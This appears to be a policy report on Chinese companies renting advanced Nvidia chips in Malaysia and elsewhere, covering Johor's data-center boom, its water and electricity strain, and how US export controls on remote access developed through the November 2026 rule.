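The best-documented case is in Norway, where the British neocloud Nscale rented B200 chips to ByteDance. Nscale's filings for its US stock market listing include a $105 million loan agreement, first signed in June 2025, that finances 2,304 B200s at a data center in Glomfjord. According to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), the agreement names a cloud contract with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company that the Financial Times identified as a ByteDance subsidiary. The chip count comes from a document filed with a US regulator, so it is about as reliable as such figures get, but the link to ByteDance rests on one newspaper's reporting.

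Nscale's Chinese business extends beyond that contract. Around 1 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had leasing deals worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies. Nscale's total revenue in 2025 was $33 million. Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra series, at an Nscale site in Indonesia, and ByteDance has leases in Iceland and Norway, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the Tencent figure to the newspaper's unnamed sources. Nscale also held talks with Alibaba, apparently without a final deal. The deals are at different stages, so the $3 billion does not measure how much computing Chinese companies already use.

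ByteDance was also considering a site in Indonesia when the Aolani plan became public. The Decoder notes that The Wall Street Journal had reported ByteDance was in talks to use more than 7,000 B200 chips there. That would be about a fifth the size of the Malaysian cluster. The coverage doesn't include the outcome of the talks.

Tencent has made bigger deals. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In 2026 it signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced chips in several of the American company Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia, as people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times. Some of those may be in Malaysia, since Dina does not list the countries. The lease is worth about $7 billion:

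$7 billion ÷ 100,000 chips ÷ 5 years = $14,000 per chip per year

Over the full term, Tencent would pay $70,000 a chip, almost the same as the estimated hardware cost in the Aolani plan, though Oracle also has to supply the building and electricity. Tencent is paying about 30% of the total, or roughly $2.1 billion, in advance. It isn't known whether ByteDance made a similar arrangement with Aolani, but large advance payments do occur in this business.

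### How much computing do Chinese firms rent?

Analysts usually convert chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. This method ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20s in China for inference and makes the country's domestic computing capacity for inference look somewhat smaller than it is.

ChinaTalk tried to count chips from every source. It used Epoch AI's estimates for legal purchases and relied mainly on shipment figures for Chinese chips. For smuggled and rented chips, it ran simulations that repeatedly drew random values from a plausible range for each unknown.

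| Source of computing | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with 1.8 million in China and about 1 million (36%) rented abroad. The rented figure is the weakest of the four. It starts from guesses about particular clusters, the most important being one that ByteDance uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. A multiplier then accounts for undiscovered rentals.

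A companion article from ChinaTalk estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is mildly reassuring because the two authors did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second article acknowledges a lot of guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. The match also concerns only the total, so it doesn't confirm that a third of the computing is abroad.

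For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing reserved for leading American AI companies. That left about 9 million, an extreme ceiling because it assumes that Chinese companies rent all of it. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from rentals reported by journalists, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. That estimate seems too low, because the Norwegian contract became public only in September 2026, more than a year after Nscale signed the loan for the chips, and other neoclouds that never file for a stock market listing may have similar customers.

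The Institute for Progress published a newer estimate in October 2026. Like ChinaTalk, it added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It put China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, with about 24% of that, or 1.1 million, rented abroad. The rented amount is close to ChinaTalk's figure from the spring, but the share is lower, mainly because the Institute for Progress estimates that China has far more computing at home.

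The known deals make a total of about a million H100 equivalents plausible. Tencent's Oracle lease would account for 250,000 if all the chips are as fast as a B200, at 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip. The Aolani cluster would add 90,000, and Tencent's Japanese and Indonesian deals and the Norwegian contract about 58,000 more. That is roughly 400,000, excluding ByteDance's Oracle cluster in Johor and any deals the press has not reported. However, some of these chips are not yet installed, and "about a million" could easily be off by half in either direction. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 even the US government was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas.

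Rentals were growing quickly before the US rule changed. The Institute for Progress projected that they would reach 2.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, almost a third of China's expected total. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that rented capacity was running short by early November 2026. Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve more of it abroad before Washington could tighten the rules, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The rule changed about a week later.

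## How did Malaysia become a data-center hub, and who may build there?

Malaysia's data-center industry is concentrated in Johor, the southern state that faces Singapore across a strait less than a kilometer wide at its narrowest. The industry grew quickly there mainly because Singapore stopped accepting new data centers. Johor also has cheap land and electricity, but so do other parts of Southeast Asia.

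In 2019 Singapore's government paused approvals for new data centers after a decade of construction had strained its supplies of land, water and electricity. It resumed them in 2022 on stricter terms. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), Johor was by far the biggest beneficiary, gaining $35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba invested there.

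Singapore still rations new data-center capacity. In August 2026 it awarded 200 megawatts, split equally among four operators, and the ratings agency Fitch noted that applicants had asked for far more. Johor had 2,486 megawatts planned, more than 12 times what Singapore awarded, according to Huxiu's *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026). The article first appeared on a WeChat account, but many of its figures come from Fitch, the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield and Malaysia's state electricity company.

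Johor benefits from being close to Singapore, where many customers are and the region's undersea cables meet. Data takes less than five milliseconds to travel between Singapore and Nusajaya in southern Johor, so a bank can keep its computers in Johor without its customers noticing a delay. The short distance also helps companies that run AI models for users in the region.

The most striking difference in cost is for land. Cushman & Wakefield puts industrial land at $600 to $900 a square foot in Singapore and $17 to $33 in Johor. In the second quarter of 2026, the developer DayOne paid $98 million for about 65 acres in Johor, or $34 a square foot. The same area would have cost $1.7 billion at Singapore's lowest price.

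Electricity costs $0.178 to $0.281 a kilowatt-hour in Singapore and $0.10 to $0.12 in Johor. A cluster like the one in the ByteDance report, drawing about 76 megawatts all year, would use roughly 666 million kilowatt-hours. At the middle of each range:

666 million × $0.11 ≈ $73 million a year in Johor

666 million × $0.23 ≈ $153 million a year in Singapore

The saving of $80 million a year is large, but the chips would cost about $2.5 billion, so a delay in switching them on could easily cost more than the saving. Indonesia's electricity is also much cheaper than Johor's, at under $0.07. Price alone therefore doesn't explain why so many companies chose Johor.

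Huxiu puts more weight on how quickly data centers can connect to the grid. Tenaga Nasional, the state utility, created a fast track that cut the wait from 36 months to as little as 12, and it had connected 33 projects this way by March 2026. It is also spending RM43 billion (about $10.8 billion) on the grid, much of it in Johor. This explanation is convincing because AI chips lose value quickly while they sit unused without power.

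Tax breaks also help. Qualifying companies in the special economic zone that Johor shares with Singapore pay 5% corporate tax for up to 15 years, instead of Malaysia's standard 24%. A national scheme for digital companies offers exemptions of five to ten years. But other countries in the region offer similar incentives, so tax breaks probably mattered less than the land and the grid.

### How much has been built?

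Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Such totals can overstate actual spending because Malaysian officials count investment when they approve a project, often years before anyone spends the money.

The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), a federal agency, approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved, as Mustaffa reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

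By 1 November 2026, 60 data-center projects worth RM368.39 billion (about $90 billion) had been approved in Peninsular Malaysia since the government set up a Data Centre Task Force in 2025. Only four were operating, while 13 were under construction and 43 were still being planned. These figures come from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), as reported in Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*.

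These totals probably count different things, because if the task force alone approved $90 billion in less than two years, CNA's figure leaves almost nothing for the previous four years. In mid-October the Digital Ministry reported only 27 task-force approvals, worth RM225.97 billion, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). The task force is unlikely to have approved 33 more projects in two weeks, so the ministries may have used different cutoff dates or definitions of approval.

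The trade minister, Johari Ghani, uses a wider count of 117 data centers. These are approved projects, some operating and others under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026), although Mustaffa writes that Malaysia "has" 117. The 57 not in MITI's count presumably predate the task force or are in Malaysian Borneo.

Megawatts are a better guide than ringgit to what has been built. In mid-2026, Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 megawatts running in Johor, up 24% in six months, with 602 under construction and 2,486 planned. JLL, another property consultancy, expects Johor to reach 7,000 megawatts if developers complete everything in the pipeline. That is eight times the capacity when JLL made the estimate, which implies that about 875 megawatts were running then. The two consultancies roughly agree about what is running, but JLL's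 total for all stages is two thirds higher than Cushman & Wakefield's. The gap is understandable, since a plan can be little more than an announcement.

Developers are also building outside Johor. Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,039 megawatts under construction nationwide, so more than 400 were elsewhere in Malaysia. Many of these are probably in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, which approved 39 projects between 2021 and 2025, according to The Star's *Almost 40 data centres approved in Selangor* (2026).

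The electricity figures show the gap between approval and use most clearly. The first figure, the combined maximum demand of the 117 projects, comes from Johari. The next two come from The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026), and the last two come from Tenaga Nasional, as reported by Huxiu.

| Measure | Megawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand of all 117 approved projects | 23,500 | November 2026 |
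| Electricity supply approved for data centers | 12,300 | August 2026 |
| Peak demand that the government expects | 8,390 | 2030 |
| Supply already connected | 4,500 | March 2026 |
| Electricity actually drawn | 1,054 | March 2026 |

In March, data centers were drawing about 23% of the power that Tenaga Nasional had connected for them. This low share does not necessarily indicate a bubble, because it was up from 17% a year earlier and tenants often take six months to a year to fill a new building with servers. Johor's vacancy rate was only 0.7%, but a tenant can lease a hall long before it fills the racks.

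The government evidently doesn't expect the approved projects to use their full allowance soon, since its forecast for 2030 is about a third of their combined maximum demand. Quoting 23,500 megawatts as the size of Malaysia's industry overstates what was running in 2026 by a factor of about 20.

### Who are the landlords and tenants?

Two of Johor's big data-center landlords began as parts of Chinese companies. DayOne, now based in Singapore, was the overseas business of GDS, a large Chinese data-center operator, until GDS spun it off. In October 2026 seven banks lent DayOne another RM15 billion for Johor, doubling its financing there to RM30 billion (about $7.3 billion), according to Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026). Bridge Data Centres grew out of the Chinese operator Chindata, and the American investment firm Bain Capital backs it.

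Chinese origins alone do not make a landlord Chinese under the US headquarters test, which concerns only present headquarters.

Other data-center operators are still Chinese. ZDATA runs a data center in Johor, and Alibaba opened a cloud region there in June 2026. They operate alongside NTT of Japan and American companies such as Equinix and Microsoft.

ByteDance is the best-known Chinese tenant. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing included a ByteDance cluster at an Oracle site in Johor. Huxiu also names ByteDance as the main tenant of MY06, a Bridge project in the state with a promised investment of RM11.5 billion (about $2.8 billion) and room for about 36,000 B200s. The number of chips matches the Aolani report, and the investment is close to the Wall Street Journal's figure for the hardware cost. MY06 may be the building that Aolani intended to use, but Huxiu's description of the site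 does not name a neocloud, and the article may combine separate news reports.

Landlords with Chinese roots finish a site in 8 to 12 months, Huxiu reports, while European and American competitors take 24 to 36. Much of the difference comes from assembling equipment in a factory and then installing it at the site. The 8 to 12 months cannot include the wait for a large transformer, which takes 29 to 48 months to arrive, so a developer has to order one well before it starts building.

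Chinese customers also bargain harder over price. An expert on a Goldman Sachs conference call said that some accept less backup equipment, even going without diesel generators, in return for lower rent. This is reasonable for training, because engineers regularly save a copy of the model and can restart from it after a power cut, but riskier for a service with millions of users.

There is no good estimate of how much of Malaysia's capacity Chinese companies use. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in Southeast Asia for future AI demand, half of it for Chinese clients. This is weak evidence about Malaysia today, because it is one anonymous person's view of future capacity across the region. The source added that operators reserve electricity early to lock in the price, and that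 the profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. Some of the reserved capacity may therefore have no customer.

MIDA's figures by country don't help much either. In the first nine months of 2026, MIDA approved about RM60 billion of investment from the United States and about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. These figures cover every industry, and together they exceed the total for data centers. A project by DayOne or Aolani could also count as Singaporean, whoever its customers are.

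A single customer can still make up a noticeable part of the market. If all of Aolani's capacity were in Johor, its 80 megawatts would be about 7% of the state's running capacity, and the 580 megawatts it hopes to have by 2027 would equal more than half.

### How does a project get approved?

Chinese companies may build and own data centers in Malaysia. Like any other developer, they need the federal government to approve the investment, the state to permit the site, and utilities to supply electricity and water.

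MIDA deals with investors on behalf of the federal government. Since February 2025, the Data Centre Task Force has also approved projects. Its approval does not guarantee that a site will get what it needs, because the states make many of the practical decisions. In October 2026, Johari warned state governments against promising too much water to data centers and said they sometimes approve projects without considering how much is available (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026).

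In Johor, a developer applies to the state's data-center coordination committee, which must do a technical evaluation before the project can receive planning permission. According to Huxiu, Johor limits a data center's total electricity use to 1.8 times what its computers use, and its water use to 1.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. A site with 100 megawatts of computers could therefore draw up to 180 megawatts in Johor, but only 125 under the terms of Singapore's latest awards.

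Developers in Johor must also show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects some of it to be renewable. They then need a connection from Tenaga Nasional, whose five-year "take-or-pay" contracts require data centers to pay for an agreed amount of electricity whether or not they use it.

Johor has tightened its rules most visibly on water. In late 2025 the state banned two categories of data center in which a single facility could need as much as 50 million liters a day. It has approved a total of about 21 million liters a day for the 19 data centers now operating, which first requested 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026).

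The allocation is probably stricter in practice than the efficiency limit. If the 19 sites hold nearly all of the 1,110 megawatts running in Johor, they would use about 26.6 million kilowatt-hours a day at full power:

21.3 million liters ÷ 26.6 million kWh ≈ 0.8 liters per kWh

That is well under the limit of 1.4. Operators that need more can look for other sources or cool their servers differently. ZDATA told Reuters that it uses only treated wastewater, and NTT is installing a closed cooling system that reuses the same water.

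Selangor has not banned any type of data center. It checks proposals against international efficiency standards and requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems and chip design. Developers may go elsewhere if Malaysian states become too strict. An analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters that he was already seeing more inquiries about Thailand, although he considered Johor among the most stable locations.

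The conditions these officials and companies describe concern electricity, water, efficiency and local suppliers. None depends on the nationality of a data center's customers or on the chips it installs. A landlord could meet them all and still lease the whole building to a neocloud whose only customer is ByteDance. Malaysia separately requires permits for AI chips shipped out of or through the country.

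In late November 2026, after the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related companies, MITI had MIDA instruct data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. This instruction comes closest to a restriction on customers, but it applies to named companies, not Chinese customers in general. Johari also said that operators buying American chips must comply with US rules, so Malaysia relies mainly on the United States to decide who may use those chips.

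### What does Malaysia gain?

Data centers create few permanent jobs for the money they cost. The 27 projects in the Digital Ministry's count involve RM225.97 billion of investment and should create 4,053 jobs, 3,523 of them highly skilled, according to Sumali's *Pelaburan pusat data RM225.97 bilion dijangka jana 4,053 pekerjaan* (2026). That is about RM56 million, or nearly $14 million, per job.

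MITI's rule of thumb is that a data center needs one or two permanent staff per megawatt. Construction takes many more people, about 800 to 1,200 at a time for every 100 megawatts, but lasts only 18 to 36 months. The ministry says the industry had created 8,435 jobs by November 2026. Malaysia has a little over 1,000 megawatts in use, which implies only 1,000 to 2,000 permanent jobs, so most of the 8,435 were probably temporary construction jobs.

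Most of the investment in the Aolani plan would pay for servers from a Californian company. At 80 megawatts, the data center would employ 80 to 160 people permanently. Tenaga Nasional would sell it about $73 million of electricity a year. Huxiu puts rent for AI data centers at $200 to $250 per kilowatt per month, which would bring the landlord roughly $190 million to $240 million a year. How much of that rent stays in Malaysia depends on who owns the building, and many of the large landlords are foreign.

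Tax revenue is harder to judge because the ministries' tallies cover investment and jobs, not tax paid. A company on the 5% rate pays about a fifth of the normal tax on its profits, but Malaysia may still gain if these companies would otherwise have built in Thailand or Indonesia.

Local companies benefit if they win orders or can rent computing power themselves. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment for Selangor's government, told Reuters that data centers have historically "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". His state introduced its 30% rule for this reason. Aolani said that its planned 500 megawatts would also support local demand, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026), but it did not promise a specific share. Without a reserved share, Malaysian companies have to compete for the chips with customers as large as ByteDance.

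### The strain on water and power

Johor's government says that data centers have little effect on its water supply. The 21 million liters a day approved for them are 1.05% of the state's average output of treated water, and the government denies that data centers caused its reservoir levels to fall, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026).

The denial is plausible for now, since data centers using 1% of the state's water are unlikely to cause a shortage on their own. But a statewide average can hide a shortage in one district, and the industry is still growing. If developers complete everything that Cushman & Wakefield counted in Johor, and the data centers use water at the same rate, they would need about 80 million liters a day, or 4% of current output. Recycled water and closed cooling systems could reduce that figure.

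Data centers put a bigger burden on Malaysia's electricity supply than on its water supply. According to the country's central bank, a 50-megawatt data center can use as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. On that basis, the 1,054 megawatts that data centers drew in March would supply about 460,000 households, and the power they are forecast to need in 2030 would supply 3.7 million.

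More and more of this electricity comes from gas, Daniele reported in *Malaysia’s gas-guzzling data centre boom clashes with its clean energy goals* (2026). *Data centres are driving up Malaysia's emissions* (2026), by the civil-society group Aliran, maps 66 sites and draws attention to their emissions and how close they are to homes. Protests over a complex at Johor's southern tip were the first of their kind in the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has responded that strict environmental conditions are already in place, according to The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026).

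Some operators reduce their demand on the grid. Bridge said that solar energy supplies more than half of the power at its Johor operations. But solar panels produce nothing at night, so a data center that runs around the clock still needs batteries or other power stations.

Data centers also create a financial risk. Malaysia has to build power stations and transmission lines that will last for decades, but some operators commit for much shorter periods. This could make the cost harder to recover, according to Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system*. Tenaga Nasional's take-or-pay contracts protect the utility for only five years. If large tenants leave after that and nobody replaces them, other electricity customers or the state may have to pay for the unused equipment.

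Projects that depend on Chinese demand add to this risk because the US government can cut off their supply of chips. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identified them as a weak point in an industry whose financing and returns were already in doubt.

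## Was the rental legal under US rules before November 2026?

The rental was probably legal. Until 19 November 2026, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. A neocloud in Malaysia could serve ByteDance without a license if it was not itself Chinese, kept the chips, and did not know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Wiley reads the earlier law the same way in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But BIS had set out this position in letters to individual companies, years before AI chips were rented on a large scale.

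### From the sale to the login

In the reported arrangement, Aivres first sells racks to Aolani for delivery in Malaysia. Under the headquarters test, Aivres did not in practice need a license for this sale if Aolani's ultimate parent is outside China, though it would have needed one to sell the racks to a ByteDance subsidiary.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to ship advanced chips almost anywhere. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this requirement, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. For those 18 months, companies shipping B200s to Malaysia relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it.

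Some exporters thought the promise covered Chinese subsidiaries too. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test into the same provision as the worldwide license requirement (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026), so it was unclear whether BIS had suspended both. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, BIS answered that the test had applied all along. Officials then spent the week arguing over whether their policy had left a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

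It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. One anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026). The Aolani plan did not depend on this gap, because ByteDance was not going to buy any chips.

The next step is the login by ByteDance's engineers. Under the old rules, this would need a license only if the login itself counted as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

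### What did BIS decide in 2009 and 2014?

BIS (2009) answered an unnamed company's questions about how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, which pools many separate machines. BIS replied that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". However, a provider that sends the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals is exporting them.

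BIS also decided that the provider is not normally the exporter of the results the customer takes away. This suggests that if ByteDance trained a model on Aolani's chips in Malaysia and sent it to Beijing, Aolani would not be the exporter. Because the service was outside the EAR, the provider did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

Some computers are exported from the United States under a license or license exception that restricts who may use them. In another answer, BIS said these restrictions still apply after a cloud company installs the computer, unless the company mixes its machines so thoroughly that nobody can tell which one a customer is using. BIS could therefore have controlled remote users through the conditions of an export license. It had no such conditions to enforce on B200s in Malaysia because it was not requiring licenses for them.

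BIS limited its opinion to the facts in the company's letter and warned that any deviation might change the result. The company had said that providers could not see which applications their customers ran. A 500-rack cluster for one known customer is quite different, and Aolani could easily tell which machines ByteDance was using. That might change the answer about access restrictions, but it does not obviously change the answer about the service, because ByteDance still receives no chips.

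The second opinion is weaker support than people who cite the two together tend to suggest. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered whether foreigners who use a program on a US server, without downloading it, have received an export of software. BIS said they had not, following its 2009 reasoning. The opinion did not concern hardware abroad. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called the software question a "tricky metaphysical question", since the foreign user works with the program exactly as if it were on a computer at home. Using chips remotely raises the same difficulty.

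Lawyers disagreed about how far companies could rely on such letters. DeButts (2014) counted the storefront letter as the third in a series and thought it completed the guidance on how cloud companies could legally serve customers abroad. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) had been more cautious about the first two, which it said covered only a limited range of scenarios and left users responsible for compliance. That caution looks justified for AI clusters. The letters give a clear principle, but BIS never published a letter applying it to a large cluster reserved for a Chinese company.

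### What a neocloud had to check

A neocloud had to know who owned it, because the headquarters test covered purchases by a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. It also had to consider what its customers were doing. In 2009 BIS noted that some restrictions on helping foreign weapons programs cover services as well as goods, even services otherwise outside the EAR. These restrictions applied to US persons who knew that their work would directly assist in making missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability that it would do so also counted as knowledge, so a provider couldn't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

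BIS brought AI training into this framework on 13 May 2025, when it announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025), it issued three guidance documents that day, covering Huawei's chips, the training of AI models for Chinese companies, and the warning signs of diversion.

In the training guidance, BIS said an exporter may need a license to supply a foreign cloud company if the exporter knows the company will train, for a Chinese party, models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS could also put the cloud company on the Entity List for such training, even if the company had not broken any export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

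The diversion guidance was mainly for companies that sell the chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the guidance advised sellers to get a written statement from the data center that the buyer may operate there and that the building can run the type of server in question. It also advised them to find out whether the site can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers, and to review larger sites more closely because they could give countries of concern enough chips to train AI models. Aolani's 80 megawatts in Malaysia is eight times that threshold, so if the capacity was at one site, Aivres and Nvidia had good reason to ask who would use the chips.

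If a supplier asked and learned that the customer was ByteDance, the guidance did not require it to stop. The supplier had to decide whether it knew of a forbidden use, which depends on how "could support" is read. On a broad reading, almost any large training run for a Chinese company would qualify, because a strong general-purpose model could help with intelligence work as well as office work. On a narrow reading, the supplier needs a specific reason to expect military use, such as a customer that works for the Chinese armed forces. The narrow reading seems more likely, because the broad one would mean that BIS banned most large-scale training for Chinese companies in a guidance document and then took another 18 months to write a rule on the subject.

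The old rules did not require a neocloud to report its customers to BIS or inspect their work, but BIS asked for much more when an export needed a license. Its January 2026 policy on exports to China required applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries, and required the recipient of the chips to screen its customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that this screening was meant to keep unauthorized parties, especially those tied to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely. A Singapore company installing B200s in Malaysia filed nothing with BIS, even though a Beijing company that wanted to import the much weaker H200s had to account for its remote users.

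### What would the AI Diffusion Rule have changed?

BIS nearly closed the gap in January 2025, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the parameters of the most powerful closed AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

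The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan and Taiwan, qualified for the easiest treatment, but Malaysia and Singapore did not. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, recipients of some shipments to qualifying places had to promise not to transfer the chips elsewhere, and this promise covered renting them out over the internet. BIS was by then willing to treat remote access much like a transfer, at least when setting conditions for an exception.

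A neocloud in Malaysia could have imported a small quantity of chips under an exception, applied for a license, or become a "national validated end user", a status that let a company build data centers in specified places without a separate license for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The White House put the limit for companies without special status at about 50,000 advanced chips per country. The Aolani cluster would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, so it alone would have exceeded Malaysia's limit. Aolani could have bought more with validated status, but only after satisfying US officials about its security and its business.

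The rule would have let BIS ask about the customer before the chips left the factory and refuse to let them ship, but it would not have banned renting to ByteDance outright.

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Chip and AI executives had said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Trump administration preferred narrower, risk-based controls to licensing on that scale. The objection had some force, since the rule would have had US officials controlling chip access for ordinary data centers in well over a hundred countries to catch a much smaller number of doubtful customers.

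BIS promised a replacement but did not issue one until November 2026. The arrangement between ByteDance and Aolani developed in the meantime. Shortly before the new rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, along with some activities of US persons. When a Singapore company rents computing time to a Chinese one, the rental does not fit easily into either category. Congress was working on a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would amend the 2018 law to let BIS control remote access to an item much as it controls shipments.

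Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate and was not law when the Wall Street Journal reported on the Aolani plan two months later. Export lawyers still took it seriously, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) appeared about a week after the Journal's report.

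Even under the bill, BIS would have had to write a rule to ban any rental. But the lopsided vote shows that members of both parties thought existing law left a gap. BIS eventually avoided the problem by controlling the supply of chips to data centers instead of the rental service.

### Did such deals respect the purpose of the law?

Nvidia and the neoclouds relied on more than the wording of the rules. Nvidia defended the ByteDance deal by arguing that the rules allow cloud companies to operate outside controlled countries and that American firms gain from supplying them. BIS also knew about the practice. It revised its chip controls several times between October 2022 and the end of 2024, and in October 2023 it asked the public how to deal with rented computing. Since BIS had examined the practice and left it alone, companies could reasonably conclude that BIS accepted it.

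BIS may have lacked the legal power or staff to act, or may have been slow. An agency that asks for comments about a practice because it is worried has not approved it. This argument seems right about BIS's intentions, but it is weak against a company that followed the published rules.

Critics argue that the location of the chips hardly matters to the purpose of the US controls, which was to keep Chinese companies from building AI that could strengthen China's armed forces and intelligence services. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) concedes that the Aolani deal does not show ByteDance breaking any rule, but argues that controls on shipments may slow Chinese AI less than policymakers intend if such deals keep growing.

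The headquarters test appears to support the critics. BIS barred a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary from buying chips without a license even if the chips never left Malaysia, so it was evidently concerned about more than shipments to China. Defenders of rentals can reasonably answer that the test also makes sense as a safeguard against diversion, because a subsidiary that owns chips can ship them to China, while a cloud customer cannot.

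Neoclouds can also cite their power to cut a customer off, but that power is a weak safeguard if they never examine what the customer is doing. The rules did not require them to check, and the 2009 opinion assumed that they couldn't.

The critics are largely right if ByteDance uses the chips to train its next flagship model, but renting them to run video apps for users in Brazil has little to do with the purpose of the controls. The old rules treated both uses the same way unless someone knew of a weapons or military purpose.

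### The dispute over earlier deployments

The November 2026 rule reopened the question of whether past rentals were legal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access.

In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It says that exporters already needed a license to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China, or for companies whose ultimate parent is there. Any data center already providing a large volume of computing to such companies must get a license within 90 days to continue, "or face future export restrictions". In its press release,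 BIS says the rule should keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing.

The argument depends largely on what "for" means in the license requirement. If Aolani orders racks because ByteDance has agreed to rent them, the racks are "for" ByteDance in ordinary English. If the requirement always used the word that way, Aivres needed a license to ship them, and many earlier deployments were illegal from the start.

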